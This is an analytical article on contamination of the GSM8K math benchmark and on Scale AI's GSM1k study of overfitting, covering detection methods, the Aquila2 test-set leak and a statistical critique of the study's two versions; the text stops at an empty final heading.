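# GSM8K contamination and the GSM1k overfitting study

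## GSM8K and the signs of leakage before May 2024

GSM8K, short for Grade School Math 8K, is a public set of about 8,500 math word problems that researchers at OpenAI released in October 2021. Developers of large language models routinely reported GSM8K scores for their new models, and leaderboards ranked models by those scores. The problems and their answers were on the open web, where developers also collect training text. By 2023 many researchers suspected that test questions in the training data had raised some models' scores. In May 2024 Scale AI tested this directly with GSM1k, a newly written set of similar problems. Until then the evidence came from text filters, measurements of how well models predicted the benchmark's wording, and one developer's public admission.

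### The benchmark

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out to make problems that were easy for people but hard for the models of the day. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Paid contractors wrote the problems from scratch because scraped collections tend to contain many errors and near-duplicates. Other contractors then re-solved every problem, and the team fixed or discarded those with conflicting answers.

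The dataset's public description, Hugging Face's *Grade School Math 8K*, lists 7,473 problems in the training split, which models may learn from, and 1,319 in the test split, which is reserved for measuring them. In one training problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the task is to find how many she sold in the two months. The written solution gives the May sales as 48 / 2 = 24 and the total as 48 + 24 = 72. Every problem has a worked solution like this in ordinary sentences, followed by a marker and the final number. Anyone can download both splits for free, including the solutions, under a licence that allows almost any use.

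GSM8K answers are easy to score because a program can compare one number with another. The problems were also suitably difficult for models of the time. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their own results that a model trained in the ordinary way on the training split would need 10^16 parameters, or adjustable weights, to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model has. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models across many tasks, included GSM8K, and so did Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Zhang, Da and colleagues, the Scale AI team behind GSM1k, later called GSM8K the "gold standard" for elementary mathematical reasoning in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

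### What counts as contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a benchmark's test questions or close copies of them. A model overfits to a benchmark when it scores higher on the benchmark than on new problems of the same kind and difficulty, whatever the cause. Either can occur without the other. A model may train on a test question and gain nothing from it, and a developer may tune a model so closely to the style of GSM8K that its score rises even though no test question was ever in the training data.

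The most obvious form of contamination is a verbatim copy of the test split in the training text. Paraphrased test questions are harder to find and can raise a score nearly as much. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reword the GSM8K test questions, then trained two versions of Meta's Llama 2 on the rewordings. The 7-billion-parameter version's score on the original test rose from 14.6% to 86.7%, and the 13-billion-parameter version's from 28.7% to 95.3%. Yang and colleagues concluded that rewordings should count as contamination. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) also counts paraphrased GSM8K questions as contamination, and treats them as a harder form of it.

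Training on the training split is legitimate, but it makes scores hard to compare, because a model trained on 7,473 problems of the same type as the test problems has an advantage over one that was not. The two splits are also less separate than intended. Yang and colleagues found a training problem about Diane, Alex and Allison that differs mainly in its names and numbers from a test problem about Emil, his father and his brother.

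Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty. *TinyGSM* (2023) gave a language model a grade-school problem and asked it for ten similar ones with solutions written as Python programs. A model with only 1.3 billion parameters reached 81.5% on GSM8K, which the paper attributes partly to this data. Such a score alone cannot show whether a model is skilled at grade-school arithmetic or only at GSM8K's kind of question.

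### Overlap filters and the GPT-4 disclosure

Developers usually guard against contamination by searching for overlapping text. They cut each test question into runs of consecutive words, called n-grams, and look for the same runs in the training data. When they find a match, they mark the training document for removal or flag the test question as suspect. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's used strings of 50 characters.

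A filter that looks for short runs of matching words would flag unrelated text that shares a common phrase, while one that requires a long run misses reworded copies. Yang and colleagues illustrated the second problem with a GSM8K question about a woman whose ducks "lay 16 eggs per day", three of which she eats for breakfast. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day" and she has three for her morning meal. The numbers, arithmetic and answer are the same, but the two texts share no run of more than four words, so a filter set to ten or thirteen words misses the copy.

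The best-known disclosure about GSM8K training data relied on a filter of this type. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, against 57.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. An appendix said that OpenAI had mixed part of GSM8K's training split into GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematics. These problems made up a tiny fraction of the training data, and OpenAI held some of the split back, so GPT-4 may or may not have trained on any particular problem.

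To check for the test split, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training text, then searched the training text for three random 50-character strings from each question. The appendix describes this as a check that the test set was absent, but a table in the same document lists contamination of about 1% for GSM8K, estimated from a sample of the questions. The two statements may be compatible, since OpenAI warned that the method produces false matches and misses altered copies. One per cent of the test split is about 13 questions, so verbatim copies could account for roughly one point of the 92. This estimate leaves out paraphrases, which the search could not have found.

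OpenAI advised readers to place the result somewhere between the score of a model given only a few-shot prompt, which shows a few solved examples before the question, and the score of a model tuned specifically for the benchmark. This was sensible advice, but a single leaderboard column can't show that caveat. The 35-point lead over GPT-3.5 should also be interpreted with care, because only GPT-4's entry in the table has a note that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

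### Measuring how well models predict the benchmark

Outsiders rarely have access to training data, so they usually cannot run an overlap search. They can still measure a model's loss on a text, which is the average negative log probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). Lower loss means the model predicted the text better. Training on a text lowers a model's loss on it, often by much more than on similar texts.

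A team at the Chinese company Kunlun used this in October 2023. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Skywork*, measured the loss of 14 models on GSM8K's training split, on its test split, and on a reference set of GSM8K-like problems that GPT-4 had written. A model that had trained on none of the three should show about the same loss on each. Unusually low loss on the training split would point to training on that split or on very similar data, and a test loss well below the reference loss would point to contamination. Six of the 14 show the range of outcomes:

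| Model | Loss on training split | Loss on test split | Loss on GPT-4's problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| Skywork-13B | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.72 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Aquila2-34B | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.29 |

Most of the 14 models had nearly equal losses on the official training and test splits. Five of them (ChatGLM3-6B, Baichuan2-13B, Aquila2-34B and two sizes of Qwen) had markedly lower losses on the training split, and Wei and colleagues inferred that these had probably been trained heavily on it or on similar data. Such training is permitted, though it was not disclosed. Aquila2-34B had an ordinary loss of 1.29 on the problems generated by GPT-4, close to that of LLaMA2-13B, but its loss on the real test questions was 0.51 lower. The next largest difference in that direction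 was 0.11, for Qwen-14B. Wei and colleagues noted the anomaly but left its cause to further study.

Within weeks, the developer of Aquila2-34B, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), announced that the cause was GSM8K test data in the model's training data. It made the announcement in an edit to the model's public description, BAAI's *Update README.md*, dated 16 November 2023 in the revision history of BAAI's *Aquila2-34B* page. All 1,319 test questions were in a mathematical dataset of more than two million items that a partner team had recommended. That team had removed duplicates and checked quality but had not searched for GSM8K. BAAI withdrew its GSM8K results. It then searched all two trillion tokens of its training data for other test sets, according to the description of the chat version, BAAI's *AquilaChat2 34B*.

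This is the firmest evidence from the period. It shows that an entire test split could accidentally enter a well-resourced model's training data through a supplier. It is also the only confirmed case of the loss comparison detecting a leak. Because the whole split had leaked, it remained unknown how small a leak the method could detect.

Smaller differences are less reliable. In March 2024 the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) repeated the comparison and reported losses for Qwen-7B of 0.78 on the training split, 1.33 on the test split and 1.20 on the reference set. Wei and colleagues had reported 0.64, 1.07 and 1.10 for a model of the same name. Both sets of figures show heavy exposure to the training split, but the test loss is clearly above the reference loss in the InternLM2 report and slightly below it in Wei and colleagues' results. Details of the calculation or the choice of reference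 problems can evidently change the result by 0.1 or more. The InternLM2 report also gave losses for its own models. InternLM2-7B had a loss of 1.14 on the training split and 1.48 on the test split, while an earlier base version showed no such difference.

### Asking models to complete the questions

A month later Xu, Wang and colleagues extended the search to 31 models in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024). They measured each model's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on the solutions only. They also ran a completion test, in which they cut each problem and its solution at five random points, gave the model everything before the cut, and counted how often it produced the next five tokens exactly. As *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) illustrates, a model that continues "Jerica is" with "twice Louis' age", word for word as in a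 GSM8K question, has very likely trained on that question.

Stronger models predict all text better, so Xu and colleagues needed a baseline. They had ChatGPT paraphrase the benchmark three times and calculated how much lower each model scored on the paraphrases than on the original. A model that completed 38.47% of the sequences in the original training split and 21.52% in the paraphrases would show a relative fall of (38.47 − 21.52) / 38.47, or about 44%. They then subtracted the fall on the test split from the fall on the training split, which cancels any effect of ChatGPT's style. A large positive result suggests that the model trained on the training split, and a clearly negative one suggests test-set contamination.

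The Llama models and Mistral-7B came out near zero, while the Aquila2, Qwen and InternLM2 models came out high, in line with the loss comparisons. Qwen-1.8B, a small model, completed all five sequences correctly in 223 problems from GSM8K's training split. This is evidence of memorization, meaning that the model stored particular training texts, but not of contamination. The same model also completed 25 test problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. Xu and colleagues use "leakage" for the exposure of either split, so readers who take it to mean only test questions will think the GSM8K findings are more serious than they are.

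Xu and colleagues acknowledged that their method misses contamination when both splits are in the training data, because the two falls cancel and the model looks clean. The completion test was supposed to help in such cases, but it relied on exact matching and failed on Aquila2-34B, the one model known to be contaminated. The model wrote "The answer is" where GSM8K has its marker before the final number, which Xu and colleagues took as a sign that its training copy had been in a different format.

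### From exposure to points

None of these measurements shows how many points a leak added to a score. In two experiments with deliberate leaks, the effect varied widely with the model and the rest of the training data. When Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the GSM8K test questions, it scored 100%. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, trained the same model on a mixture of many benchmarks. Its GSM8K score rose from 12.96% to 23.88% with only the training splits in the mixture, and to 37.60% when they added the test prompts and all the test sets. After training on the same full mixture, phi-1.5 fell from 28.51% to 22.82%.

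Training on related material can also produce large gains. Wei and colleagues continued training an early, weak version of their own model on a billion tokens of school and university exercises, and its GSM8K score rose from 6.9% to 40.7%. A sudden jump in a published score is therefore poor evidence of contamination on its own.

Ideally, a researcher would measure the effect of a leak by training the same model twice, with and without the test questions, but only the developer can do this, and it is very expensive. A more practical method is to give finished models new problems of the same kind and difficulty and see whether their scores drop. Xu and colleagues considered using new exam questions for their own baseline but chose paraphrases because it is hard to match the difficulty of an existing benchmark. Scale AI hired people to write new problems matched to GSM8K.

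## How GSM1k was built and what its two versions found

GSM1k follows a method from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image classifiers. They took new images from the original sources and labelled them using the original instructions. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

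Recht and colleagues thought it unlikely that the lower scores on the new images came from researchers spending years tuning their classifiers to the old test images. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and the best ones generally lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the top classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the weaker ones fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If tuning had produced the later gains, the later classifiers should have lost more. The team also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images, and concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

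The paper also gives a way to split up such a drop. With L for a model's error rate, S for the old test set, S′ for the new one, and D and D′ for the populations of possible questions behind them:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, is the distortion caused by fitting a model to the particular questions in the old test set. The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The remaining term, L_D′ − L_S′, is sampling error, which depends on which questions happened to end up in the new set. To detect overfitting on GSM8K, Scale AI therefore had to match the difficulty of the old problems closely and write enough new ones to keep sampling error small.

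### Writing and filtering the problems

Scale AI hired annotators in the United States at $20 to $25 an hour. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem in the final set, including quality checks and experiments on difficulty. Annotators were not allowed to use chatbots, paraphrase GSM8K problems or reuse the same setting, and every answer had to be a positive whole number.

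For each task, annotators saw three GSM8K problems with the same estimated number of steps and were asked to write a new problem of that length. Zhang and colleagues estimated the steps automatically by counting the tags that mark each calculation in GSM8K's own solutions. They called this a rough measure because the solutions are not all formatted alike and a problem with more steps is not always harder. They requested short and long problems in the same proportions as in GSM8K.

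In one of the new problems, Lee buys six shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 on the trade. He needs a profit of 24 / 6 = $4 per share, so he must sell at $44.

Trusted annotators reviewed each problem, then other annotators solved it without seeing the intended solution. The team discarded any problem where the second answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a further audit by Scale AI's quality team. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, and language models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the team dropped problems until the answers were similar in size. This left 1,250 problems in the first version of the paper and 1,205 in the revised version. Scale AI initially kept the set private to prevent it from leaking too.

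A second solver catches wrong answers but can miss ambiguous wording if they make the same assumption as the problem's writer. In one published example, Janet has finished listening to 12 of 20 albums on a Thursday and must finish the rest by Saturday. The official answer of four a day is right only if she listens to nothing more on Thursday. Models lost points on GSM1k because of problems like this, but GSM8K has faulty problems too, and nobody has published a comparison of how common they are in the two benchmarks.

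### Checks on difficulty

Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways that GSM1k and GSM8K were comparable. In the first check, 19 annotators who had not written any problems saw five problems at a time, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and were rewarded for identifying the GSM1k problem. They were right in 263 of 1,205 attempts (21.83%), compared with the 241 (20%) expected from guessing, a difference that could easily be due to luck. This suggests that the new problems look like the old ones, but it doesn't show that they are equally difficult.

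The timed test measured difficulty more directly. Fourteen annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues inferred that GSM1k was about as hard as GSM8K and perhaps slightly easier. But the annotators solved only 57 GSM8K problems and 61 GSM1k problems in total, which is very little data. With the reported standard deviations (0.93 and 1.11), and treating the two sets of results as independent, a 95% interval for the difference in averages runs from about 0.5 fewer problems on GSM1k to 1.1 more. The result is therefore consistent with GSM1k being roughly a tenth harder. The test also measured how fast people worked, which doesn't count toward a model's score.

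The remaining check used two language models that had probably never trained on GSM8K. In the first version, GPT-2 XL solved 2.1% of GSM8K and 1.7% of GSM1k, and GPT-NeoX-20B solved 5.9% and 5.6%. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in 2022, after GSM8K and not before it as Zhang and colleagues wrote, though its training text was older. The larger problem is that these scores are too low to reveal much. If GSM1k were hard enough to cut scores by a tenth, GPT-NeoX-20B would lose about 0.6 points, less than the comparison's standard error of 0.9 points.

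None of this suggests that GSM1k is much harder than GSM8K. But the checks are too weak to rule out a difference in difficulty that would change scores by a few points, and many of the gaps in the revised version are only that large.

### Running and scoring the models

The team ran the models with a modified copy of the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks. Each prompt contained five worked examples, picked at random from GSM8K's training split for each question, followed by a question from one of the two test sets. The program took the last number in the response as the answer, so a correct solution in an unexpected format could be marked wrong, for example if the model added a remark containing another number or wrote "24.0" instead of 24.

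To see how much this mattered, the revised version compares automatic answer extraction with extraction by people for 11 models. The effect on scores was sometimes very large. Claude 3 Opus scored 80.2% on GSM8K by machine and 95.5% by hand, and Claude 3 Sonnet went from 71.9% to 92.6%. The effect on gaps was much smaller, because the same errors lowered both scores. Claude 3 Opus had a gap of −2.3 points by machine and +0.3 by hand. (The published table subtracts in the opposite order, so its signs are reversed.)

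Zhang and colleagues found no meaningful difference in overfitting between the two methods, but they chose these models mainly for their high scores, and most had small gaps to begin with. The exception was CodeLlama 34B Instruct, with a gap of 4.9 points by machine and 4.7 by hand. The comparison included no Phi, Yi or Xwin model, and Mistral Large was the only model from Mistral, so it does not show whether extraction errors contributed to the gaps that drew the most attention.

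### The two versions

The paper's version history shows that Zhang and colleagues first posted it on 1 May 2024, with two small updates by 3 May, and replaced it with the revised version on 22 November. The first version reported accuracy drops of up to 13%. The revised one, which Zhang and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, reports drops of up to 8%. Both figures are in percentage points. Some of the best-known gaps shrank by more than half, while others hardly moved:

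| Model | Gap in first version | Gap in revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap of any model | 13.4 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 13.4 | 7.2 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 9.8 | 4.0 |
| Phi-2 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The only comment in the version history gives the conference track and does not mention the new figures. The two known changes are that the team raised the limit on a model's response from 256 to 1,000 tokens and cut the set from 1,250 problems to 1,205. The paper does not separate their effects.

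Removing 45 problems from GSM1k can explain only part of the drop in the models' gaps. In the first version, Phi-3-mini-4k solved 855 of 1,250 problems, or 68.4%. If it had failed all 45 of the problems that the team later removed, its score would rise to 855 / 1,205, or 71.0%. Its gap fell by 5.8 points, so the removal accounts for at most 2.6 of them. For Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, the same calculation gives at most 2.8 of 7.3 points. These limits assume that the other problems stayed the same, but the team did reword a few of the published examples.

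The response limit is the more likely cause of the rest. When a model runs out of tokens partway through a solution, the last number in its response is an intermediate result, and the program marks the answer wrong. This would have widened the gaps if solutions to GSM1k problems tended to be longer than those to GSM8K problems. Whatever the cause, the researchers' later run did not reproduce the gaps that the first version reported for Mixtral and Phi-3.

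### Which gaps are larger than chance

Even a model with no overfitting would rarely get identical scores on two sets of this size. Zhang and colleagues used a two-proportion z-test, which divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by luck. In the revised version Phi-2 scored 56.6% on GSM8K and 50.4% on GSM1k, which corresponds to 747 of 1,319 problems and 607 of 1,205. The calculation first pools the two scores:

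pooled accuracy = (747 + 607) / (1,319 + 1,205) = 0.536

standard error = √(0.536 × 0.464 × (1/1,319 + 1/1,205)) = 0.0199

z = (0.5663 − 0.5037) / 0.0199 ≈ 3.15

A positive gap with z above 1.96 would occur by chance about once in 40 tests. In the revised table for the standard prompt, 17 of 63 models exceed 1.96, compared with the one or two expected by chance. In the first version, 34 of 69 did, though its list of models was somewhat different.

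Testing so many models calls for a stricter standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, which for 63 models raises the required z to about 3.36. Three models in the revised version meet this standard, down from 16 in the first, and Phi-2 narrowly misses it. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL is one of the three because its gap is at least 6.7 points, which is enough at any level of accuracy.

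The revised paper describes the p-values in its tables as two-tailed, meaning that they test for a gap in either direction, but they are one-tailed. For a positive gap, this makes them half the two-tailed values. For example, a z of 1.826 appears with a p-value of 0.034, when the two-tailed value is 0.068. A reader who looks for p-values below 0.05 will therefore count too many models as overfit. The first version's p-values were correctly two-tailed.

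All the models answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. If GSM1k happened to contain a few more awkward problems than GSM8K, many models would show a positive gap. The 17 significant gaps are therefore much weaker evidence than gaps from 17 separate experiments would be. These tests also cannot distinguish overfitting from a real difference in difficulty, since they only assess whether chance could explain the gaps.

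### The pattern across model families

Comparing models with similar GSM8K scores helps show whether the gaps arose because GSM1k's problems were harder. Recht and colleagues found that weaker classifiers lost more on slightly harder images, so harder problems could explain why mid-level language models had larger gaps than the best ones. Harder problems would not so easily explain large differences between models at the same level. In the first version, Llama-2-70B, Gemma-7B and Xwin-Math-7B all scored between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, and scored 51.6%, 46.4% and 42.8% on GSM1k. The response limit may account for part of this spread, but harder problems alone should have affected all three models about equally.

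The gaps also clustered by model family. In the first version, all four of Microsoft's Phi models had positive gaps, from 4.8 to 9.8 points. Two Yi chat models had gaps of 7.3 and 7.1 points, and two Xwin-Math models had gaps of 10.1 each. Every Mistral model had a positive gap except the largest, Mistral Large, which scored 85.3% on both sets. The gaps in these families remain mostly positive in the revised version, but its abstract no longer names Phi and Mistral as examples of overfitting. Neither Microsoft nor Mistral appears to have published a reply to the study.

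The strongest models of the time showed little or no gap in either version. In the first, the gap was −0.7 points for GPT-4, −2.3 for Claude 3 Opus and +1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These small gaps are limited evidence of clean training data. With answers extracted by hand, Claude 3 Opus solved 95.2% of the new problems, so even a complete leak of GSM8K could have raised its GSM8K score by only about five points.

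A model with a positive gap could still solve new problems. Phi-3-mini-4k had one of the largest gaps in the first version but solved 68.4% of problems it could not have seen before. Zhang and colleagues noted that this was close to the score of DBRX Instruct, which has almost 35 times as many parameters.

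## Whether memorization explains the gaps

Zhang and colleagues suspected that some models scored higher on GSM8K because they had memorized part of its test split. To test this without seeing the training data, they measured how much probability each model gave to the text of GSM8K and checked whether models that gave it higher probability also had larger gaps.

### The likelihood test

Like the earlier loss comparisons, the test starts from the log probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text. Zhang and colleagues added these up to get the text's log-likelihood, then divided the sum by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens:

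per-character log-likelihood = (1/c) Σ log p(x_i | x_<i)

Here x_i is the i-th token, x_<i is everything before it, and c is the number of characters. The result is negative, and values closer to zero mean the model predicted the text better.

Dividing the log-likelihood by length makes long and short problems comparable. The team counted characters instead of tokens because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a 200-character question a total log-likelihood of −100, but one splits it into 40 tokens and the other into 50. The models predicted the question equally well, and both average −0.5 per character, but their averages per token are −2.5 and −2.0.

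The test relies on the assumption that a model that assigns a high likelihood to GSM8K text was exposed to it earlier. If contamination caused the overfitting, models that assign higher likelihoods should have larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k accuracy.

In the revised version of the study, models with larger gaps between their GSM8K and GSM1k scores tended to assign higher per-character log-likelihoods to GSM8K questions, but the correlation was modest. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.36 (p = 0.03). Kendall's tau, which compares the rankings pair by pair, was 0.29. Pearson's r², the share of variance that a straight line explains, was 0.26, though Zhang and colleagues gave it less weight because the relationship did not look linear. Each additional percentage point of gap was associated with a rise of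 0.012 in per-character log-likelihood, enough to make a 200-character question about 11 times as probable. The first version reported a Spearman correlation of 0.32, also with p = 0.03, and a Pearson r² of 0.15.

### Correlation or squared correlation

The abstract of the revised version gives 0.36 as "Spearman's r²", while the main text describes it as a rank correlation. If 0.36 were already squared, the correlation would be 0.6, and likelihood would account for 36% of the variance in the models' gap rankings. If 0.36 is the correlation itself, likelihood accounts for about 13% (0.36²).

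The p-value helps to settle the matter. For a correlation r across n models, the usual test statistic is

t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

A correlation of r = 0.36 reaches p = 0.03 with about 36 models. At r = 0.6, about 13 models would be enough, and 36 would give a p-value near 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues do not state in the text how many models the comparison included, but their revised results cover 63 models, 47 of which have public weights. They also singled out five models as outliers, which would be a strangely large share of only 13 models.

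The reported Kendall's tau of 0.29 also fits a Spearman correlation of 0.36 better than one of 0.6. In ordinary data, a Spearman correlation of 0.36 goes with a tau of about 0.24, and one of 0.6 with a tau of about 0.42.

The 13% figure is therefore almost certainly right, and the equivalent for the first version is 10%. But the mislabelled form appears in later work, including *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes a new method for detecting contamination.

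Even the corrected figure is uncertain. With 36 independent models, a 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.03 to 0.6. But the models are not independent. Eleven of the 47 with public weights are versions of Meta's CodeLlama, and models from one family tend to have similar training data.

### The missing comparison

A model trained on many grade-school word problems will also predict new ones well, so the earlier loss comparisons included a set of fresh reference problems. GSM1k could have been the reference set here, but neither version of the paper reports the models' likelihoods on it.

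The omission can matter a lot. In the Skywork comparison, Skywork-13B's loss on the GSM8K test split was 0.35 lower than LLaMA2-13B's, but its loss on the reference problems was also 0.33 lower, so almost none of the difference was specific to GSM8K.

Other researchers have built such a comparison into their methods. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compared each benchmark with both memorized text and clean text as baselines. *LogitTrace* (2025) defines a text as memorized if its likelihood is high and exceeds that of every alternative continuation by a set margin. The GSM1k analysis tested only for high likelihood.

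The choice of comparison text matters too. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) redefined the arithmetic operators in GSM8K problems but kept the wording and numbers. Across four models, a contamination test flagged between 21% and 78% of the original problems and none of the altered ones. The paper concludes that memorization is the only remaining explanation. But solutions that use redefined arithmetic are unlike normal text, so novelty is not the only difference between the altered problems and the originals.

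GSM1k would be a closer match, provided that its wording does not differ systematically from GSM8K's. *Excess Separability* proposes checking this first by testing whether superficial features alone can distinguish the two sets. Without such controls, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is right to call the correlation an association that does not isolate contamination from other explanations.

### The outliers

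Several models do not fit the pattern. Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest per-character log-likelihood in the comparison, and Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, the same model after further training to follow instructions, had the highest. Yet their gaps were nearly the same, at 9.2 and 9.9 points in the first version and 2.0 and 2.6 in the revised one. Mixtral-8x22B was also one of the strongest open models of its time, so it is odd that it predicted simple English word problems worse than every other model. A fault in the measurement could be responsible.

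Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had a large gap (7.2 points in the revised version) but a relatively low likelihood. Its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, using a second model, the reward model, to score the steps of its solutions. Zhang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the reward model may have passed on information about correct solutions to GSM8K problems, even if the problems were never in the training data. This is plausible because a model can practise writing its own solutions without becoming better at predicting the official text.

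Llemma, a family of models for mathematics, by contrast assigned GSM8K a high likelihood but, according to Zhang and colleagues, showed minimal overfitting. Both versions of their paper omit Llemma from the results tables, so readers cannot check the size of its gap. Llemma's developers published its training data and found very few GSM8K examples in it. The high likelihood could simply come from training on a lot of mathematical text.

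Zhang and colleagues concluded from these cases that contamination is probably not the full explanation for overfitting.

### Training for the benchmark

The GSM1k paper proposes two possible causes besides memorization. Developers may collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or they may save many checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) and release the one with the best GSM8K score.

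Choosing the checkpoint with the highest GSM8K score would raise the reported result through luck. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error on 1,319 questions is about 1.2 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best of them would score about 1.8 points above its true level on average. Real checkpoints get mostly the same questions right, so the effect should be smaller. It could contribute to a two-point gap, but it is too small to explain a seven-point gap.

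The evidence for benchmark-like training is much stronger, at least as a cause of high GSM8K scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models, which had not gone through tuning for chat or instructions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe adding instruction data and other task-like material to pretraining. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted this equation:

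A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and c_e is the level of compute above which accuracy starts to rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. The coefficient θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones at equal compute, which was 19.1 points on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics examples, and the advantage fell to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from this training than newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar material. The team also reproduced the effect deliberately by training only the older models on the examples, which raised their GSM8K scores by 22.3 points on average. Giving the trained and untrained copies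 the same further training removed the difference.

This supports the first half of Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that models can gain many points on GSM8K without its test questions. It does not show that such training produces a gap. If the extra examples made a model better at grade-school arithmetic in general, its GSM1k score would rise just as much. A gap would appear only if the training taught something more useful on GSM8K than on GSM1k, such as GSM8K's typical phrasing or most common kinds of problem. The main experiments tested models on GSM8K but not GSM1k, so they cannot show whether this happened.

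Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training data partly by benchmark results. In the revised GSM1k results, Gemma-7B has a gap of 4.3 points and Llama-3-8B has a gap of 5.4. But the gap is only 1.5 points for the smaller Gemma-2B and 1.1 for the larger Llama-3-70B, so the practice does not lead to a large gap in every model.

### Changing the examples in the prompt

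Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with an alternative prompt, which replaced the five GSM8K examples with eight solved problems from elsewhere and ended each solution with a sentence giving the answer. In the first version, this reduced gaps by about one point on average. Their hypothesis was that GSM8K examples are more likely to activate a model's memorization of GSM8K. The revised version drops this hypothesis, and its results show why it is doubtful:

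| Model | GSM8K / GSM1k, standard prompt | Gap | GSM8K / GSM1k, alternative prompt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2 / 69.0 | 6.2 | 77.4 / 75.1 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9 / 82.5 | 4.4 | 87.0 / 87.6 | −0.5 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6 / 50.4 | 6.3 | 55.2 / 51.8 | 3.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 / 75.4 | 7.2 | 82.0 / 74.6 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.7 / 21.7 | −3.1 | 76.0 / 69.6 | 6.4 |

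If the standard prompt had triggered memorized answers, removing the GSM8K examples should have lowered scores on GSM8K. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-medium-128k, the GSM8K score stayed level or rose, and the gap shrank because the GSM1k score rose by five or six points. The new format may have improved performance on both sets, which would have hidden a loss of memorized answers. A simpler explanation is that something about the standard prompt lowered these models' scores on GSM1k.

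Math-Shepherd's gap did not shrink, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL had a positive gap only with the alternative prompt. DeepSeek's gap was negative with the standard prompt, but its accuracy was only 18.7%, compared with 76.0% with the alternative, so the negative gap probably reflects answer formatting more than the model's ability. Across all 63 models, the gap fell for 40 and rose for 22, and the average fell from 2.1 points to 1.5.

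Mixtral-8x22B, the most striking example in the first version, is also no longer strong evidence of memorization. Its gap fell from 9.2 points to 1.9 when the team changed the prompt. The revised version allowed longer responses, and the gap was only 2.0 points with the standard prompt, so cut-off solutions may have caused much of the original difference.

In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the examples' source from the effect of the prompt's format. They filled the alternative prompt's format with two random selections of GSM8K problems. Results varied considerably between the two selections, although the overall pattern of gaps remained. A change in one model's gap from one prompt to another is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the examples' source.

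The GSM1k researchers also varied the number of GSM8K examples in the standard prompt from one to ten for the most overfit model families. Every model had a gap at almost every number of examples, so the gaps do not depend on using exactly five. The experiment did not test prompts without GSM8K examples.

### Overfitting and real ability

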